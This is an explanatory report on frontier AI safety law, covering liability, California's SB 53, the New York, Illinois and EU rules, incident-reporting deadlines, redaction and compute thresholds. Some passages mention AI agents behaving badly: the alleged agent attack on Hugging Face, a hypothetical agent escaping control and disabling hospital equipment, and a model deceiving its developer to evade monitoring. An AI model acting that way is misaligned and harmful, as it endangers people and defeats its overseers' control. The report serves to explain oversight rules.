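*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through negligence law. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and that failure harms someone. A widely used standard, such as the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can help a court decide what counts as reasonable care.

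Following common practice is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio, which could have warned its crew of a storm. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

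B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on monitoring to prevent an accident that would cause $1 billion in damage. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, P × L is $10 million and the developer should pay for the monitoring. If the chance is 0.1%, P × L is only $1 million and the developer can reasonably do without it. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophic AI accident that precisely, so a court would probably lean heavily on what other developers do.

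The nearest AI example is a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state relies on laws against public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and does not claim negligence. American regulators have used a similar theory since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under this theory, a company doesn't have to make a promise, but it can be liable for deceiving people if it makes one and breaks it.

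The allegations remain unproven. In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

#### Buyers and insurers

In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask for documents such as model or system cards when they buy large language models. Developers don't have to sell to the government, but those that want to must now provide such documents. The policy came from an order by President Donald Trump against political bias in AI, so it does not require agencies to check for catastrophic risks.

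Insurers could demand more documentation. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear power that found that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass. This insurance is mainly for businesses worried about ordinary failures, such as an agent giving a customer false information. Catastrophic risk is much harder to insure because insurers have no past claims to base prices on, and the loss could exceed what any insurer could pay. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power through a 1957 law that limits operators' liability.

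### How did California get from a veto to a law?

State senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, went well beyond documentation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, submit to outside audits and be able to shut down their models. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

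Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked for a better one from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

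*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead writers, had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the group knew the evidence that voluntary disclosure was patchy.

Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which had begun that year as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July the committee proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in a later analysis that the bill had changed to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

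The Legislature explained in SB 53 that the major developers had made it good practice to publish a safety framework, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory and standardised, but the law only made it mandatory.

#### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended law is much closer to California's. Illinois later enacted a frontier AI law.

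Utah's HB 286 closely followed California's law. It used the same three figures, covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, placing the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, and giving developers 15 days to report an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

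#### The recommendations of November 2026

After a summer in which AI agents attacked outside organisations, Governor Newsom asked a new group of experts how to strengthen California's laws. Their recommendations, published on November 18, 2026, bring back much of what he had vetoed two years earlier. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) contrasts them with the voluntary approach in Washington.

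| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Developers write a protocol and use reasonable safeguards | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Audits | Developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Licensed auditors test models throughout development |
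| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developers must be able to shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |

The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Another recommendation would let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI. State officials, rather than developers, might choose the auditor for each model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court.

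None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7 and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. If the Legislature agrees, California will move from a reporting duty to performance standards, which will involve an official decision about what is safe enough.

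### What did the companies want?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that the law would require practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competition from pushing them to disclose less. Supporting the law was also easy for Anthropic, because it already published most of what the law required.

OpenAI's position changed more. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to expand SB 53. It wanted developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security.

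In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, the law it later asked California to strengthen. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the request a "surprising 180" and said OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but that bill did not exist then. OpenAI's position did change, but going from fighting a strict bill to asking for additions to a mild law is not a complete reversal. The additions would also have burdened OpenAI relatively little, since it had to improve its monitoring after the attack anyway, and its competitors would have had to do the same.

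#### Burden and capture

Business groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. A common objection to such laws is that start-ups can't afford the paperwork. The committee responded in July 2025 by limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and the final law applies its heaviest duties only to those with more than $500 million. Few start-ups earn that much or train models on the scale the law covers.

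Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue it. Incumbents often support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but SB 53's thresholds make that a poor explanation for Anthropic's support for the law.

A more plausible kind of capture is that legislators copy what the big developers already do. Those developers would then have effectively written the law, and it may require little of them. So few people work on these questions that the same person can advise on policy and later work for a developer. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the November 2026 recommendations on the company's behalf. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and those recommendations would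 make Anthropic do much more than it does now.

#### A patchwork of state laws

The technology industry's main complaint is that every state may write different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a guess about economic growth.

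State rules can conflict. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's Matt Schruers gives the example of laws that make websites check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do so. Conflict is a weaker objection to frontier AI laws, because New York moved its law closer to California's and a developer can use much of the same framework in both states. The problem will grow if California adopts its new recommendations and other states don't.

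### Will Congress override the states?

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. The industry's supporters first tried to do this without replacing the state laws with a federal safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered "onerous".

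An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) points out in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But legal pressure can still lead a state to change its law. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI law, the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version drops many testing requirements.

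#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). KPBS describes the agreement as nonbinding. It resembles the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and kept unevenly, but the promise of an outside auditor is more specific than most of those commitments.

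#### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties much like California's. Large developers would have to publish a framework, comply with it and report safety incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed auditors. The Commerce Department would oversee them. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) adds that the government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

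The bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the California law. On November 19, after Democrats had won control of both houses, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a "floor", which would override only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, for example, it would override California's current 15-day limit but not a new state limit of 48 hours.

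A floor is harder to apply when one law is stricter in some ways and looser in others. If a state had a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. A floor would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which the industry wanted to avoid. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

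#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been pitching its own AI safety bill to US lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds details from a Politico report. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

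The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold would limit the government's power to stop a model. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in similar terms, but uses the definition to determine which risks a developer has to write about.

The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its own bill is consistent with that position if it counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

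### Does compulsory disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Companies have used it to challenge several disclosure laws, with mixed results.

The most important case for disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn that clients who lost might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, saying that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied the same test to country-of-origin labels on meat, even though they were not meant to prevent deception.

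A year later, the same court struck down a rule that made companies say if their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges thought the phrase implied moral blame. And in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions. The notice concerned services that the centres did not provide, on a subject that was anything but uncontroversial. (The Becerra in the title is California's governor-elect, who was then its attorney general.)

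Two decisions from 2024 are closer to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. In both cases the judges thought the state was making companies express opinions on contested subjects.

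A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, because the law makes developers write about catastrophic risk from AI, and people disagree strongly about whether that risk exists. One good reply is that the 2024 cases concerned lawful speech by the companies' users, whereas a safety test concerns the company's own product. Another is that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, including that the risk is negligible. A third is that companies have had to disclose risks to investors since the 1930s, and the Supreme Court has cited this kind of regulation as compatible with the First Amendment.

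These replies work better for the facts in a system card, such as the share of known software flaws that a model found, than for judgements, such as an overall rating of "low" for catastrophic risk. A court might be less willing to let the state demand a judgement. A law that required specific test results would be safer from this objection than one that required general opinions about risk, but it would need agreement on how to run the tests.

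xAI has already raised the objection against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, arguing that the law both compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

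## What must AI developers now document by law?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most powerful AI models to write a safety framework, report on each new model and tell officials about serious incidents. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's law and parts of Illinois's will apply from January 1, 2027. The states rely mainly on short public summaries, while the EU asks for longer documents that go mostly to officials. None of the four sets a passing score for a safety test.

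### Who has to comply?

The three state laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Engineers usually estimate the number of operations as

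6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them are not frontier developers.

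The EU's rules cover more companies. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it (with some exemptions for open-source models), and developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, notes that a developer can avoid the extra duties only with a waiver from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

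### What do the states require?

New York and Illinois copied much of their text from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. California requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the developer to do so "in detail", but doesn't define how much detail is enough.

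The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This only partly solves the problem of quiet revisions that Zhu documented, because a developer could justify its main change and leave readers to find the rest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. This is better, although several of the revisions in Zhu's study also came with a changelog.

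#### The transparency report

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold need only give the following in its transparency report for a new model: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This information would fit on one page, and the report does not have to include test results.

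A large developer must also include in its transparency report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few specific things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escape its developer's control. The report can therefore leave out bias, privacy and most other everyday harms.

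Developers can put all this in a system card instead of writing a separate report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. It doesn't define the format, so a searchable PDF might qualify, even though tables are hard to extract from PDFs.

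#### Reports for officials

Large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are normally due every three months and go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. The public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests.

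The same offices receive reports of critical safety incidents, which all frontier developers must file. The three laws define four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

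This list is narrow. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not normally have to report the theft until it led to death or injury, even though the developer could no longer control who used the model.

Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give them 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Officials will produce anonymised yearly reports on incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that it may be hard to include much detail without revealing which company was involved.

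#### Fines

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The fines cover missing documents, unreported incidents, failure to follow the developer's own framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines.

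These fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it. An attorney general might still try to use a general law against unfair business practices, like the one California has used against OpenAI.

### What does the EU require?

The AI Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

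#### The Model Documentation Form

Every developer covered by these rules must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested its model. This includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.

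The transparency chapter of the European Commission's code puts both sets of information in one Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office can see the number of parameters, for example, while those companies get only a range. Developers that sign the code agree to keep the form for ten years after the model's release.

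The public doesn't automatically see any of this. The main document that every developer must publish is the training-data summary.

#### The Framework and the Model Report

The form covers a model's characteristics more than its dangers, so the code adds two documents for models with systemic risk: a Safety and Security Framework and a Safety and Security Model Report.

The Framework is the EU's version of a safety framework. The developer must divide each major risk into tiers, explain which levels it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which the state laws don't require. The code also covers harmful manipulation, which the state definitions of catastrophic risk leave out.

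The Framework also describes who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's October 2026 study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, divides this responsibility into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking that the arrangement works. The study includes a detailed checklist because this part of the code needed clarification.

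The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the developer must describe its tests, its safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state what would invalidate that explanation. In a Californian transparency report, the developer can summarise the results without having to justify the remaining risk.

The AI Office receives both documents in full. The code asks developers to publish summarised versions only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

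A developer that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, can show that it complies by comparing its own measures with the code's, but Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office may ask it more questions. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How do the laws compare?

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
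|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, every two years | Same statement, every year | Notice to the Commission |
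| Public documents | Framework, transparency report | Framework, transparency report | Transparency report, then framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | Training-data summary, and summaries of the Framework and Model Report if necessary |
| Documents for officials | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Same as California | Same as California | Full Framework and Model Report, incident reports, technical documentation on request |
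| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The state laws specify the topics and deadlines but leave the substance to developers. One developer could test for biological weapons with a short multiple-choice exam, and another could spend months watching volunteers work with the model in a laboratory. Both would comply if each described its test in its framework and carried it out. Developers also choose which score counts as dangerous. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to American securities law, which also leaves the judgement to the public.

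The EU code goes into more detail about how developers test. Kodama and Chen list some of its conditions for evaluators, including enough computing power, access to a helpful-only version of the model if one exists, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days with the model before release. A developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. But the developer defines its own risk tiers and decides, at least initially, whether the risk is acceptable.

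A single framework can serve several regulators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the EU code with parts of SB 53, taking most of its structure from the code because the code requires more.

### What would one developer have to do?

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 plans to release its first frontier model on Monday, March 15, 2027, in both the United States and the EU. It is training the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states, and the model is far above the EU threshold. The developer has also signed the EU code.

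| | Before release | At release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a framework | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | Send internal-use summaries every three months, review the framework every year |
| New York | File a disclosure statement, pay a share of the regulator's costs, publish a framework | Publish the same report | Same as California, plus a new statement every two years |
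| Illinois | File a disclosure statement, pay a fee | Publish the same report, with machine-readable summaries | Send internal-use summaries every three months, then publish a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028 |
| EU | Notify the Commission, finish the Framework, assess the risks, bring in outside evaluators | Send the Model Report, have the technical documentation ready, publish the training-data summary | Monitor the model, update the Model Report, reassess the Framework every year |

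The EU timetable starts first. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations. If it gives notice on November 16, 2026, the code allows it four weeks, until December 14, to confirm its Framework. The code also requires confirmation at least two weeks before release, but for a release on March 15, 2027, that deadline would fall later, on March 1. The AI Office must receive the full text within five business days of confirmation. Evaluators who need 20 business days with the model before release would have to start by February 15, if there are no public holidays in that period.

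New York has opened its registration portal, and The Paypers reports that large developers must register by January 1. From then on, a developer can't legally build, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. Illinois has almost the same rule.

Illinois's transparency report requirement has no delayed start, so the developer must publish a report in March 2027. That report must summarise risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. The simplest solution is for the developer to summarise the assessments made under its Californian framework.

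The code requires developers to update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months after release, so in this case by September 15. They have to update a report sooner if new evidence undermines their reasons for accepting the risk.

California could fine a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue up to $1 million (0.05% of that revenue) for skipping a required document. The EU could fine it up to $60 million (3%).

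#### When something goes wrong

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, June 9, the developer's staff learn from logs that an agent running on the model has escaped its user's control. It has broken into hospital networks in Chicago and Madrid and switched off equipment. A patient has died, and the agent is still active. The hospitals can restore their systems from backups.

This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because a loss of control has caused a death. Assuming that the logs are clear enough to start every clock, the deadlines are:

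- Thursday, June 10, 9 a.m.: tell the police or another appropriate authority, because more people could die. All three state laws require this within 24 hours.
- Saturday, June 12, 9 a.m.: report to the regulators in New York and Illinois, and to Illinois's attorney general.
- Monday, June 14: send the AI Office an initial report. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Thursday, June 24: report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

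Several EU deadlines could apply to one incident. A death alone would have given the developer ten days to report, and serious harm to someone's health would have given it 15. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the shortest limit, two days, covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it is only reasonably suspected. If the developer had reason to think the hospitals couldn't recover, its report would have been due on June 11.

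The reporting deadlines run from different events. Suppose the developer has strong evidence from its logs on June 9 that the model was responsible, but confirms it only on June 16. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief", so its reports would already be late by June 16. California counts from "discovering" the incident, and the developer could argue that it discovered nothing until June 16, which would give it until July 1. The EU counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

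The reports themselves also differ. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and developers may add to this later. According to act legal, a developer in the EU that lacks some information at first must record that it is missing. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. These reports must analyse the root cause. If the developer resolved the incident on July 30, its final report would be due by September 28.

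All three states let their officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, which would mean fewer separate deadlines. Congress has not yet passed such a law.

### What can developers keep secret?

The state laws let a developer redact a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

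Some redactions are clearly sensible, such as the details of weapons-related tests. A complete description of a developer's classifiers would also make them easier to evade. The case for redacting trade secrets is less clear, but if they had no protection, the developers that test most carefully would reveal the most to their rivals. Some might then test less so that they have less to publish.

The developer decides which redactions are "necessary". No official has to approve them, and the laws give readers no way to challenge them. If a developer reports that it removed two paragraphs for public safety, a reader can't tell whether they contained instructions for a weapon or an alarming test score. The trade-secret exception could also cover a lot. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that its owner tries to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know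 it. A developer could argue that a poor test result fits that description.

The 1986 right-to-know law for chemicals handles trade secrets better. To withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, a plant must justify the claim to the EPA and give the agency the chemical's real name. Anyone can then ask the EPA to review the claim.

The AI Office is in a similar position to the EPA, because it sees the full Framework and Model Report and must keep confidential information secret. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send California officials the unredacted framework or transparency report, although the attorney general might obtain them in an investigation. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to see the unredacted versions. New York's regulator can write further rules, including one requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

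A developer can leave information out of a transparency report without redacting it. The report only has to summarise the developer's assessments, so the developer can omit an awkward result without marking or explaining the gap. The omission would break the law only if it made the report materially misleading. This seems a bigger loophole than the redaction rules, because readers can at least see a redaction.

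SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A contract with a strong secrecy clause could therefore remove part of the duty to publish.

### What do the thresholds leave out?

Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is until it exists. The threshold also spares thousands of small companies from paperwork. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and aimed at models that need an extraordinary amount of computing power. But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do.

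DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how far the two can differ. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula above gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about one-thirtieth of the states' threshold and one-third of the EU's, yet V3 competed with some of the leading American models of the time. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers. The state thresholds don't count computing power that customers use after training.

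Another gap concerns companies that modify someone else's model. A company could download an openly published frontier model and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. That company doesn't appear to be a frontier developer under the state laws, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

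The revenue threshold is harder to defend. A model is just as dangerous if its developer has few sales, and a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to write a report. A start-up with billions from investors but no product would have to publish only the one-page transparency report, and it would face no fine for failing to do so. The threshold also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 wouldn't have the duties of a large developer until January 2028.

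Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release, however powerful it is. A large developer must still cover internal use in its framework and send officials its confidential summaries, but the public might not learn that the model exists.

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The European Commission has more flexibility, because it can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that threshold. That flexibility makes it harder for a developer to know in advance which rules will apply.

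### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

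China requires companies to file a safety assessment with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Unlike the American and European laws, its technical standard includes a pass mark. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions mainly test whether a model avoids politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise illegal content, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

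## What goes wrong when safety evaluations have no common metric?

Without a common metric, two developers can test equally dangerous models and publish very different scores, and readers can't tell whether the gap comes from the models or the tests. The American and European laws don't solve this, because they leave most of the testing method to developers. The clearest examples from 2026 come from tests of programming and puzzle-solving, where many of the details are public. Developers face the same choices about method when they test for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders see much less of those choices.

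### What can change a score?

#### The tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and for a year and a half it was a standard test of how well models program. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The hidden tests for one problem looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The description of another problem covered only one of the three bugs that its tests checked.

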